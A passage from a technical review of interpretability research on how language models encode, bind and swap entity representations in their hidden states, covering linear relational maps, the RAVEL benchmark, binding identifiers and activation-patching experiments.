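| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Faithfulness exceeded 60% for just under half of the relations. A baseline map with $\beta = 0$, which ignores the subject, matched the model 17% of the time on average.

Linear methods do worst mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J can name the chief executives of 69 companies in the dataset, yet no linear method exceeded 6% on that relation. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at one layer. The model could also look up the chief executive only after combining the company with the question, so the company's vector would never contain the answer. The failure of a linear map is consistent with both explanations.

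Whether an attribute can be read from an entity's vector also depends on the layer. In GPT-J, maps for an athlete's sport work on vectors from about layer 7 to layer 17 and then fail abruptly. When the researchers removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport had to follow the name directly, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. They suspect that late layers overwrite information about the athlete with information used to predict the next word. Because each layer has its own map, these results show only whether an attribute is readable at a given layer.

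An entity's vector can contain a fact that the model is about to contradict. The researchers gave GPT-J prompts that state a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then ask about the same fact. The model almost always repeated the falsehood. But when they applied the linear map for the prompt's relation to the vector at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first in 54% of 11,891 such prompts and in the top three in 71%.

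### From landmarks to countries

Morand and colleagues changed the method in two ways. They map a landmark's vector to its country's vector, $z_{\text{Eiffel Tower}} \mapsto z_{\text{France}}$, rather than to the state that precedes an answer. They also fit the map by regression, minimising the squared error on 50 landmarks whose country the model can name correctly. A task vector then makes the model generate the name represented by the resulting vector. This lets them check the full name, whereas Hernandez and colleagues checked only its first token. The output matched the country's name exactly for 74% of the test landmarks.

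This is the paper's main evidence that entity representations can be manipulated. It is an advance in one respect, because the map's output works as an entity vector, at least to the extent that the model can name the country from it.

But 50 examples are very few for a map with millions of parameters. If gradient descent starts from $W = 0$ and $b = 0$, every output of the trained map is a weighted sum of the country vectors in its training examples. Such a map can sort landmarks among those countries, but it would have little chance of producing the vector of any other country. The full dataset covers 91 countries, so 50 landmarks can't include them all. The 74% may therefore come mostly from countries with many landmarks. Morand and colleagues don't report results for countries missing from the training examples, or the accuracy of always answering with the most common country.

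The averaged and cleaned vectors are better at producing names than the plain last-token vector, but they did worse on this test. Morand and colleagues conclude that making the vectors better at producing names removes some semantic information.

The reason is fairly clear for averaged vectors. Geva and colleagues found that facts accumulate at the last token of a name and much less at the first, so averaging mixes the last token's vector, which encodes many facts, with vectors that mostly encode pieces of the name.

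The loss from cleaning is harder to interpret. The cleaning step is itself a linear map, $z \mapsto Cz + c$. If $C$ is invertible, no information is lost, because any linear map $L$ that works on the original vectors has a counterpart that works equally well on the cleaned ones:

$$Lz = LC^{-1}\left[(Cz + c) - c\right].$$

In that case cleaning only makes some features larger and others smaller, and a regression with 50 examples may miss the ones that have become small. Repeating the test with several hundred landmarks would show whether their vectors still encode the country. The test also cleans the country's vector, which is the regression's target, and this may make it harder to predict.

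Either way, the result complicates the idea of isolating an entity, because what counts as noise depends on the goal. Morand and colleagues trained the cleaning step to help the model write the entity's name, so cleaning is probably useful for identifying which entity a vector represents, but not for using the entity's country. The trade-off is also weak evidence that the name and the country lie partly in different directions, because a map that amplified both equally would not have made one easier to recover and the other harder.

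### What an entity brings to mind

Rohweder and colleagues tried to explain why linear maps work for some relations and fail for others. They suspected that the difference comes mostly from the subject's vector, and that a relation is easy to decode when the model already associates the answer with the subject. To test this, they needed a way to list the subject's associations without mentioning any relation.

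They put an entity $e$ into the prompt "[entity] is known for" and compute

$$\text{CEL}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(s_e - s_i),$$

where $s_i$ are the vectors of other entities of the same type and $J_i$ are the Jacobians at those entities. The unembedding matrix turns the result into a ranking of tokens. This is the contrastive entity lens, which is not Morand's Entity Lens. The subtraction is meant to remove what the entities have in common, so that the lens would show "vodka" or "Kremlin" for Russia instead of "Europe".

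Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 7B, the rank of the model's answer under this lens correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out each type of subject in turn, and it rose slightly when they controlled for how common the answers are and how many subjects share each one.

The plain logit lens predicted faithfulness better than this lens in three of the seven models, including GPT-J, although in Mistral 7B the difference was tiny. Predictions were also weak for individual facts, with a median correlation within a relation of only 0.24. This is partly because the model may represent a different entity from the one in the dataset. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top associations included "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", they included "machining" and "CNC".

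The subtraction can also remove the attribute a researcher is looking for. For French speakers, the token "French" had a median rank of 47 when the comparison group contained no French speakers and 665 when it contained only French speakers. A second version of the lens, which leaves out the subtraction, kept "French" at rank 55 with the same all-French group, so the researchers prefer it. What counts as shared between entities depends on the comparison group, so there is no neutral way to subtract it. This is a problem for any method that tries to isolate an entity by removing common features.

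Rohweder and colleagues then split each linear map into a constant, which is the same for every subject, and a term that depends on the subject. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they swapped the subject terms between the capital map and the largest-city map. The capital map got 12 of the 22 right with either subject term, and none with the constant alone. The largest-city map fell from 12 to 8 after the swap. With a subject term from a prompt about currencies, the two scores dropped to 6 and 5.

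So the constant seems to determine which relation the map extracts, and for similar relations the subject terms are nearly interchangeable. If the model reads a country's capital and its largest city from much the same part of the vector, it may be hard to edit one without changing the other. The causality scores in Hernandez's experiments can't detect such side effects, because an edit counts as a success whenever the target answer changes, even if other answers change too.

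### Changing one attribute and leaving the rest

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset to measure these side effects. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least 500 entities of each type. The attributes for each city, for example, include its country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a method identifies part of a city's vector as encoding its continent. To test this, researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the value of that part. They then run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the same part of Paris's vector with Tokyo's value. The model should now answer "Asia". If they make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", the model should still answer "French".

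For an attribute $A$, let $E$ be the original entity, $E'$ the one that supplies the new value, and $\hat{y}$ the model's answer after the replacement. With $k$ attributes in total,

$$\text{Cause}(A) = \Pr\left[\hat{y} = A_{E'}\right] \quad \text{on questions about } A,$$

$$\text{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{A^* \neq A}\Pr\left[\hat{y} = A^*_{E}\right] \quad \text{on questions about each other attribute } A^*,$$

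and the final score is the average of the two. A method that changes nothing gets a perfect Iso and a Cause near zero, so it scores about 0.5. Copying Tokyo's entire vector has roughly the opposite effect and scores about the same if it works perfectly. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that includes part of RAVEL, confirms that swapping the full vector fails there because the other attributes change too.

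Huang and colleagues compared several ways of finding the relevant part of the vector in Llama-2-7B:

- Principal component analysis and sparse autoencoders split the vector into features without using the attributes. A classifier then picks the features that predict the attribute.
- An adversarial probe looks for directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from recovering the attribute.
- Differential binary masking selects individual coordinates of the vector, and trains the selection on how replacements change the model's answers.
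- Distributed alignment search (DAS) also trains on the model's answers, but it first learns a rotation of the vector, so the part it finds can be any set of directions.

For the last two, the researchers added multi-task versions that also penalise changes to the other attributes. Multi-task DAS did best overall, which suggests that attributes are spread over many coordinates. It also benefits from being trained on almost exactly what the benchmark measures, though the researchers tested it on held-out entities or prompts.

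*SAEBench* (2025) uses RAVEL to measure how well sparse autoencoders separate an entity's attributes. It covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the field, gender and country of birth of Nobel laureates. Multi-task training of both rotations and masks scored 0.87, which the benchmark uses as a target for autoencoders. Trivial methods already score about 0.5, so this is roughly three quarters of the way from there to perfect separation.

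That is a fairly strong result, because a city's country determines its continent. If a replacement moves Paris to Japan and the model still places it in Europe, the model can't be working out the continent from the new country. It must be reading the two from at least partly separate parts of the vector, which means an edited vector can describe a city that couldn't exist.

A score below 1 is ambiguous, because the attributes may be entangled in the model or the method may have missed a separation that exists. The benchmark also tests only the attributes in its dataset. A replacement that leaves the model's answers about a city's language and continent unchanged could still change its answers about the city's mayor or climate. RAVEL therefore supports the claim that one attribute can be isolated from a short list of others, for well-known entities.

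### Whether the attributes are more than word associations

A decoder may recover "France" from the Eiffel Tower's vector only because "Eiffel" and "France" often occur in the same texts. Its success would then reveal something about word statistics but little about how the model represents the tower. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested this by repeating published decoding experiments with vectors that contain only such statistics.

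Barenholtz took his data on entities from Gurnee and Tegmark, who in 2024 decoded the coordinates of places and the lifetimes of historical figures from Llama 2. They released data on 39,585 places and 37,539 people. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of linear decoder to hidden states at the last token of each name and to static embeddings, an older type of word vector that doesn't depend on context. For names of several words, he averaged the word vectors. He also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has one fixed vector per Wikipedia article, so two places called Georgia get different vectors.

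The table shows results on held-out names that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the decoder predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

| Source of the vector | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error for places | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 |
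| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Static vectors achieve much of the language models' performance, and those for whole entities match Pythia at predicting coordinates and Llama at predicting year of death. The match with Pythia is only in $R^2$, which is sensitive to a few very large errors, and Pythia's typical error is half that of the static entity vectors.

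The decoders mostly recover the country. Predicting the average position of each place's country would give an $R^2$ of about 0.96. Within countries, even Llama's predictions correlated only weakly with the true coordinates (0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude). When Barenholtz left a continent out of training, every decoder did worse on that continent than a constant prediction.

This complicates Morand's experiment, since a landmark's country is the kind of attribute that word associations provide. Rohweder and colleagues give a related reason for caution. The more often a relation's subjects and answers appeared in the same documents in OLMo's training data, the more faithful the linear map for that relation tended to be (a correlation of 0.46). The frequency of the answers alone correlated slightly more strongly with faithfulness, at 0.57.

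The objection does not show that the vector lacks the attribute. Barenholtz says his results don't rule out internal models of the world. The hypothesis about entity representations is also more modest than the claims he examines, because a vector that represents the Eiffel Tower through its associations could still be isolated and manipulated. His best static vectors are themselves entity representations, one per entity. They have an advantage because Wikipedia's links already identify the entity, whereas a language model has to work it out from the name. Averaging the input embeddings of a name's tokens gave an $R^2$ of only 0.52 to 0.60 for coordinates, so the model's layers contribute a good deal.

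The best reply to the objection comes from interventions, which Barenholtz does not include in his comparison. A static vector can predict that the Eiffel Tower is in France, but no model's answer depends on that vector. Interventions show that GPT-J's subject vectors hold such information in a form the model uses. When Hernandez and colleagues edited these vectors through their linear maps, GPT-J gave the intended new answer 81% of the time on average. In the relations they examined layer by layer, the edits worked about as often as inserting the whole vector of a subject for which the new answer is correct.

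They also found that the maps work much less well on the embedding of the subject's last token, before any layer has processed it. This supports the reply less than it seems, because that embedding is a poor measure of what can be learned from word statistics. A fairer comparison would fit maps for the same relations on Wikipedia2Vec's entity vectors.

Even with interventions, it is unclear what kind of information the model is using, since it may answer questions about landmarks by association. The high scores on RAVEL are evidence against the simplest version of this, in which a city's vector is just a bundle of associated words. France, French and Europe occur together, so replacing the country in such a vector should usually change the language too. The scores don't rule out a richer set of associations with separate directions for countries and languages, but it is not obvious how such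 a set would differ from knowing the facts.

A stronger test would use sentences in which the same words state different facts. For example, "After its move from Paris to Rome, the Eiffel Tower" and "After its move from Rome to Paris, the Eiffel Tower" have the same average static word vector. If a decoder applied to the vector at " Tower" gave Italy for the first and France for the second, these averages could not explain the difference. The test should also include versions with "to Rome from Paris", in case the result depends only on which city comes last.

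## How entities are kept apart when a text mentions several

A language model that has processed the text "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." can answer that Alice is the tall one. It can't have learned this fact in training, so its hidden states must link "tall" to Alice and "cool" to Bob. Researchers call this binding.

If a text says "Alice is tall" and then mentions Bob, the vector at "Alice" can't contain "tall", because the model processes text from left to right. The vector at "Bob" can contain both "Alice" and "tall". The last token of a name is therefore an awkward place to look for what a text says about an entity, since at a first mention its vector lacks everything the text later says about that entity and may include facts about someone else.

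*SUIT* (2025), which proposes a method for editing a model's knowledge, tests how a vector computed at a name's last token responds to changing either the name or the words before it, while keeping the other fixed. Changing the name has the larger effect, but the preceding words also matter.

### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model gives each entity and its attribute a matching label, which they call a binding ID. In the running example, "Alice" and "tall" would have label 0, and "Bob" and "cool" label 1. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the attribute with her label. They hypothesise that the label is a vector added to the content:

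$$z_{\text{Alice}} = f_E(\text{Alice}) + b_E(0), \qquad z_{\text{tall}} = f_A(\text{tall}) + b_A(0).$$

The tests mainly used LLaMA-30B, with short texts that place two people in capital cities without naming the cities. For example, Alice might live in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Replacing the vectors at "France" with those at the first country in another text made the model give the new country's capital for Alice, but didn't change its answer about Bob. The formula predicts this, because the first country has label 0 in both texts.

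To change a label without changing the content, they subtracted the vectors for the first name mentioned from those for the second and averaged the difference over 500 samples. The content of the names averages out, which leaves roughly $b_E(1) - b_E(0)$. Adding this to Alice's vectors and subtracting it from Bob's should swap their labels. They did the same for the countries.

| Intervention | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
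|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the names' labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |

Scores near zero mean that the model consistently gives the other person's city, since guessing between the two cities would be right about half the time. Swapping both sets of labels makes them match again and restores accuracy. Random vectors of the same length have almost no effect.

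The labels are also fairly general. In texts with three people, where chance is 33%, the model was right 88% of the time with label vectors from the same task, 80% with vectors from texts about food, and 71% with vectors from texts about coloured shapes.

But models don't always bind entities through a shared label. In a multiple-choice task, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the vectors at the end of each option with those from a second text, which paired the options with different letters. The tokens at those positions were identical in both texts, yet Tulu-13B almost always switched to the second text's pairing. The vectors must therefore have included the option's letter, not just a label shared with it.

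Where labels are additive, they are a manageable problem for isolation, because a researcher can give every entity the same one. Removing the label altogether is harder. For any vector $c$,

$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) = \left[f_E(e) + c\right] + \left[b_E(k) - c\right],$$

so the hidden states don't determine where the entity ends and the label begins. Only differences between labels, or between entities, are well defined.

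We can also learn little about the layer-agnostic hypothesis from these experiments, because Feng and Steinhardt changed the vectors at every layer at once. They also changed the vectors for the token after each name, because that token carries binding information too. Their names were single tokens, so the results don't show how a label combines with a name the model has to assemble from several tokens.

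### Retrieval by position, content or pointer

A label that records an entity's place in the text works well for two people but less well for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three ways for a model to find what it needs:

- **By position.** Asked about Alice, the model works out that she is in the first clause and retrieves the trait from that clause.
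- **By content.** The vector at "tall" includes "Alice", so the model can search for the trait that goes with that name. The researchers call this the lexical mechanism.
- **By pointer.** Asked who is tall, the model can't search for a name whose vector includes "tall", because "Alice" came first. Instead, the vector at "tall" includes a pointer copied from "Alice", which the model uses to find her name. They call this the reflexive mechanism.

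One experiment used activation patching on pairs of texts to test whether a model retrieves an entity by the position of its clause, by the name paired with it, or by a direct pointer to it. One text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Tim loves. The other is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", with a question about what Ann loves. The vector at the last token of the second prompt was copied into the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The model should then answer "jam" if the vector specifies the second clause, "ale" if it specifies Ann, and "pie" if it contains a pointer to "pie".

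With 20 clauses, position almost entirely determined Gemma-2-2B's answers at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. There the model relied more on content and pointers, and many of its other answers came from clauses near the one position indicated. A formula combining position, content and pointers predicted the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, slightly below the 0.50 from treating every clause as equally likely. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

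This can be reconciled with an earlier result. Feng and Steinhardt changed the position encoding so that Alice's and Bob's vectors traded places, and the model's answers barely changed. In Gur-Arieh's experiments, "position" means the clause's place in the list. The vectors already encode that place, so moving them doesn't change it.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested whether the pointer simply encodes the answer. They changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the first. Patching just before retrieval no longer made the model give that answer, but patching one layer later did. A vector can therefore direct the model to an entity in the text without containing enough information to name it. The same may be true in Morand's contextual decoding, where the model can copy the name from the sentence.

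In Gemma-2-2B, pointers at the tokens of the listed items affected the answer in layers 6 to 12, while information about position and content affected it in layers 12 to 19. So even if the part of a vector that identifies Alice stayed the same across layers, a vector transplanted from layer 8 could carry different information about the sentence than one from layer 15.

### Two entities in one hidden state

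When a text describes Alice and then Bob, the vectors in the sentence about Bob can also hold Alice's traits. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences each. Each character's description implies one of 15 traits, such as patience or ambition. They trained a probe on the hidden states at the full stops, at layer 45 of 64, to predict the traits of all the characters introduced so far.

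The same trait might have one direction when it belongs to the current character and another when it belongs to an earlier one. To allow for this, the probe has several linear classifiers, called slots, which all characters share. For each character $e$, a router decides how much weight to give each slot:

$$p_e = \text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k} \alpha_{e,k}\, W_k^{\top} z\right), \qquad \alpha_e = \text{softmax}\left(R_e^{\top} z\right).$$

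Training doesn't specify what each slot is for. With four slots, one specialised in the character being described and another in the previous character. The weights of these two slots had a correlation of 0.11, so they read nearly perpendicular directions. The similarities between traits had a correlation of only 0.34 across the two slots, so the previous-entity part isn't just a rotated copy of the current-entity part.

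Overall accuracy on new prompts was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with 6.7% for guessing. These figures look low because they include characters from much earlier in the text. Of the 144 predictions per prompt, 32 concern the current character and 28 the previous one. A probe that always got the current character right and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that also got the previous character right would score about 46%. This fits the more detailed results, where accuracy was nearly perfect for the current character, high for the previous one, and much lower for the others except the first.

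The probe reads full stops rather than names, so it is only indirect evidence about the vector at "Bob". To find out what the model uses the previous-entity part for, Bogdan and Lindsey intervened on short lists like the running example:

| Question | Effect of changing the previous-entity part in Bob's sentence |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Shifts the answer towards a different character |
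| Do any neighbouring characters have opposite traits? | Makes "yes" more likely when the new trait conflicts with Bob's |
| Is anyone tall? | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Almost none |

For the last two questions, changing the vectors in Alice's own sentence did change the answer. A probe can find Alice's trait in Bob's sentence, but the model doesn't use that copy to answer direct questions about her. Direct questions are therefore a poor test of whether a vector has been isolated. After a vector for Bob is transplanted, the model might answer every question about Bob correctly even though the vector still carries information about Alice that affects comparisons between neighbours.

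Holding two complete bindings at one token seems to be harder. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," "food" must be linked to two people and two verbs. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on questions about such sentences, though most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most reliable, but how they do it is unknown.

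### A grid of entities and relations

If a text gives both Alice's birthplace and her current city, a label for Alice alone doesn't distinguish the two cities. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) report in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that the vector at each city then has two coordinates, one for the entity and one for the relation. Entities and relations are each numbered in the order the text introduces them, and each combination forms a cell in a grid.

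They generated short stories with three entities and four relations, and fitted a regression to predict both coordinates from hidden states at layer 15. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the fit was nearly perfect with only two to five directions out of 4,096. The signal was strongest between roughly layers 10 and 20.

Dai and colleagues used analogy questions to test whether the model uses the grid. If Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, the prompt "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" should produce "Berlin". The model has to take the relation from "Perm" and the entity from "Jose". When they moved the vector at the example city one step along the relation direction, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer for the next relation rose. They report similar effects from moving the entity coordinate at the name in the question, and from moving either coordinate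 at the prompt's last token.

They also pushed the cities' vectors along the grid's directions without aiming for a particular cell. Accuracy fell sharply, while pushes along random directions had little effect. This control is fairly weak, since a model may be insensitive to most random directions but sensitive to many others that have nothing to do with binding. The steering experiment is more convincing because it tests a prediction about which answer should replace the original.

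It would be difficult to use one fixed projection to remove the grid from a vector. A projection fitted to stories about one subject, such as jobs, often predicted the coordinates poorly in stories about another until the researchers added the average difference between the two sets of vectors. Relations with similar meanings also have similar relation coordinates, so deleting the grid's directions could delete some of the information about what the relation means as well as its position in the grid. Most of these measurements come from the attributes rather than the names, and the stories are synthetic, so the grid may be less regular in ordinary text.

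### Stored knowledge and what the text states

The model gets everything specific about Alice from the text, but it already has stored knowledge about the Eiffel Tower. Word order can cleanly separate these two sources. In "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", the vector at " Tower" can't contain the claim about Rome, which comes later, so a country decoded there must come from stored knowledge. The vector at a later mention can contain both. Hernandez's experiments with false statements suggest that the stored fact often remains in the later vector, since a linear map still recovered the true answer in about half the cases.

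Stored facts about a name can also appear at other positions in the text. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes two parts of Qwen2.5-1.5B's hidden states, one containing stored knowledge about the current name and the other containing stored knowledge that doesn't depend on the current token. The proposed explanation is that attention copies facts from names to later positions. If so, the vector for the second landmark in a text could include facts about the first.

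A model may also separate information in the passage from information in its memory when it answers. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states from the middle layers onward differ depending on which source the answer comes from. But these are the states at the first generated token, so the result doesn't show that an entity's own vector keeps facts from the two sources in separate parts.

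When the facts change during a text, there may be no up-to-date vector for the entity. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied texts in which things are put somewhere, moved or removed. They found that models gather the relevant information at the last token, once the question is clear, rather than updating the situation step by step.

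### What has to be removed or held fixed

Suppose the vector at a name is the sum of a part for the entity and a part for everything else, including its label, the previous entity and the topic:

$$z(e, c) = f(e) + g(c).$$

If researchers place every entity in the same set of contexts and average each entity's vectors, each average is $f(e)$ plus the same constant. The difference between two averages is exactly $f(e_1) - f(e_2)$. This difference distinguishes Alice from Bob without including the label or the neighbours, but it doesn't give Alice's vector on its own.

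The sum is an assumption, and we can test it with two entities and two contexts. If it holds,

$$z(e_1, c_1) - z(e_2, c_1) - z(e_1, c_2) + z(e_2, c_2) = 0.$$

The result will rarely be exactly zero, so researchers should compare its length with that of the difference between the entities. There is some reason to expect it to be sizeable, because context can rearrange familiar concepts relative to one another. *ICLR* (2025), short for "in-context learning of representations", reports that enough examples of a new arrangement can reorganise a model's representations, though strong existing structure, such as the order of the weekdays, still dominates. *Context Is King* (2026) finds that explicitly stating new relations can override even stored structure. Neither result concerns named entities, but if context rearranges them too, no subtraction will give a vector that is valid in every context.

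The contexts should vary in everything except what identifies the entity. Averaging over both uses of "Georgia", for example, would produce a vector that represents neither the country nor the American state.

For the Eiffel Tower, this would leave a vector with the model's stored knowledge of it, but for Alice it would leave little more than the associations of a common first name. The model's information about her as a character is spread across several positions in the text, including "tall" and the full stop after it, and the model uses binding information to combine it.

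## Replacing one entity with another in the hidden states

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

They worked with features, which are learned directions much like those of a sparse autoencoder. They first manually grouped the features that seemed to represent Texas. To find features for California, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones.

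Neither state's name appears in the prompts, so Lindsey and colleagues replaced an entity that the model had inferred. The swap is good evidence that the model's answer depends on an intermediate step about the state, but weaker evidence about portability, because the researchers could choose how strongly to activate the new features. When they injected places that are not US states, some swaps required stronger activation, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into the computation. They present their examples as selected successes and say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

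### Overwriting a name

Most work on replacement copies whole hidden states instead of chosen features. Copying only the last token's vector would leave the vectors at the old name's earlier tokens unchanged. Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, avoided this by overwriting the vectors at every token of the name.

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is". Japan's vector is taken from a prompt that asks for something else about Japan, such as its currency, and written over all the tokens of "France". The swap succeeds if the model's prediction has the same first token as when the prompt contains "Japan" instead. In Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, swaps in the early to middle layers had about as much effect as changing the text. Across six relations and two prompt wordings, they succeeded 92 to 97% of the time. For landmarks and their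 countries, the rates were 94% and 96%.

The two wordings also give a rough idea of how much the surrounding text matters. The vector at "Japan" can contain information from the word "currency" in "The currency of Japan is", where "currency" comes first, but not in "Given Japan, its currency is". Swaps with the first wording succeeded only about two percentage points less often on average, so the information the vector carried over from the other question did little harm.

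These are easy conditions, because Wang and Xu kept only facts that the model already gets right with both wordings. Scoring only the first token is also lenient, since "United" begins the names of several countries. It is not entirely clear which vector they inserted. They describe it in an appendix as the vector at the name's last token, but their note on the accuracy figures mentions a mean of the vectors at the corresponding positions. Either way, a single vector seems to have replaced the whole name.

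### When the name's position stops mattering

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) compared swaps at two positions, layer by layer, in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test used 83 pairs of prompts with the same question about different items, such as the capitals of France and Japan.

| Position of the swapped vector | Success in early and middle layers | Success in late layers |
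|---|---|---|
| The token that names the item | 90–100% | 2–4% |
| The last token of the prompt | About 2% | 88–97% |

The switch came at layers 18 to 20 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, 20 to 22 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, and 24 to 26 of 32 in Phi-2, and at layer 32 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. Agarwal uses "entity" broadly. The prompts also cover past tenses of verbs and plurals of nouns, and only those about capitals and languages involve named entities.

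The last token's vector represents the prompt's question well before it represents the answer. When Agarwal inserted the last token's vector from a donor prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France, the model tended to output "French" if the insertion was at a middle layer and "Japanese" if it was at a late one. At the best middle layer for each model, the vector transferred the question without the donor's answer in 79 to 86% of cases. By this measure, the question takes effect at the last token 10 to 16 layers before the entity does.

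The late swaps at the last token are poor evidence about entity representations. By that stage the vector may contain only the answer, "Tokyo", and no longer identify Japan. The output would be the same if the vector still identified Japan, so these tests can't distinguish the two cases.

The failure of late swaps at the name is more informative, and it follows from how attention works. A transformer predicts the next token from the last position's vector alone. The name can therefore affect the prediction only if attention carries something from its position. Leaving out normalisation and showing a single head, the last position $T$ receives

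$$a_T^{k} = \sum_{j \le T} \alpha_{Tj}^{k}\, W^{k} z_j^{k-1}$$

at layer $k$, where $\alpha_{Tj}^{k}$ is the weight on position $j$ and $W^k$ determines what attention copies. If every layer above $\ell$ gives the name's position a weight near zero, and no position in between relays its content, we can replace $z_{\text{name}}^{\ell}$ with anything and the answer will stay the same.

But these small attention weights do not erase what the residual stream holds at the name's position, so a probe can still find France in a vector that no longer affects the answer. This is true of every model after the last layer, because no attention remains to move information to other positions.

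A failed swap in a late layer is therefore not evidence that the vector has lost the entity or changed format. In Phi-2, Morand and colleagues reconstructed names best from layer 22, just before Agarwal's switch. Vectors from later layers may still yield a name, but the model has mostly finished using them for questions like these.

### Copying a name from the text

The timing may depend on the task. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu et al., 2026) studied Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, on prompts it can answer by repeating a name, such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" The prompts used 100 names of one or two tokens.

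To find which layers move the name to the answer position, they let the model attend to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. They copied the name's hidden state into the window, then copied the answer position's hidden state from the end of the window into a run without the name. If the model still produced the name, attention within the window must have moved it there.

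Windows of layers in the first half of the model never worked. In the second half, one group of layers around layer 20 and another near the end did most of the copying, while the layers around 24 contributed little. The best 12-layer windows succeeded almost every time. Blocking attention to the name in the same two groups also caused the most failures, so they are sufficient and necessary for the copying. Swapping the vector at the name's position around the middle of the model should therefore still change the copied name.

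The words between the name and the answer matter too. He et al. stopped these words from attending to the name but still let the answer position attend to it. Almost half the time, the model then gave another version of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". As in Morand's example of "Yangon" for "Rangoon", the model identified the entity but lost the exact wording.

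Letting the words between the name and the answer position attend to the name at just two layers, such as 5 and 6, made exact copying much more reliable. These words seem mostly to help the answer position attend to the name rather than store it themselves. An ordinary swap at layer 15 happens after they have processed the old name and doesn't undo that processing.

### Carrying a replacement from one question to another

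*Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a swap in the hidden states reproduces the effect of changing the name in the text. A changed answer alone shows only that the swap had some effect. The paper covers six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

One of their examples replaces SLIB, a piece of software, with another called JDeveloper. They run the question "By whom was SLIB developed?" with each name and record the difference in hidden states,

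$$\Delta_{s} = H_\ell(s, \text{JDeveloper}) - H_\ell(s, \text{SLIB}),$$

where $H_\ell(s, e)$ contains the hidden states at layer $\ell$ for question $s$ about entity $e$. They do the same with a second question about the developer and take a weighted average of the two differences. They then run "Which programming language is SLIB written in?", add the averaged difference halfway through the model, and let the remaining layers continue. If the difference amounts to replacing SLIB with JDeveloper, the model should now respond as if the question had named JDeveloper.

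To score the result, they compare the probabilities of two published answers about JDeveloper: "Java", which answers this question, and "Oracle Corporation", which answers the other one. The contrast is

$$c = \log P(\text{Java}) - \log P(\text{Oracle Corporation}).$$

Let $\delta c$ be the change in this contrast when the text actually names JDeveloper, and $\widehat{\delta c}$ the change after adding the recorded difference. The error is $|\widehat{\delta c} - \delta c|$. If the real change is 3 and the transfer produces 2, the error is 1. Predicting no change would give an error of 3, so the transfer removes two thirds of the error.

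In the smallest Qwen model, over 140 questions, predicting no change had an average error of 2.869 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The transfer had an error of 1.572, so it removed

$$1 - \frac{1.572}{2.869} \approx 45\%.$$

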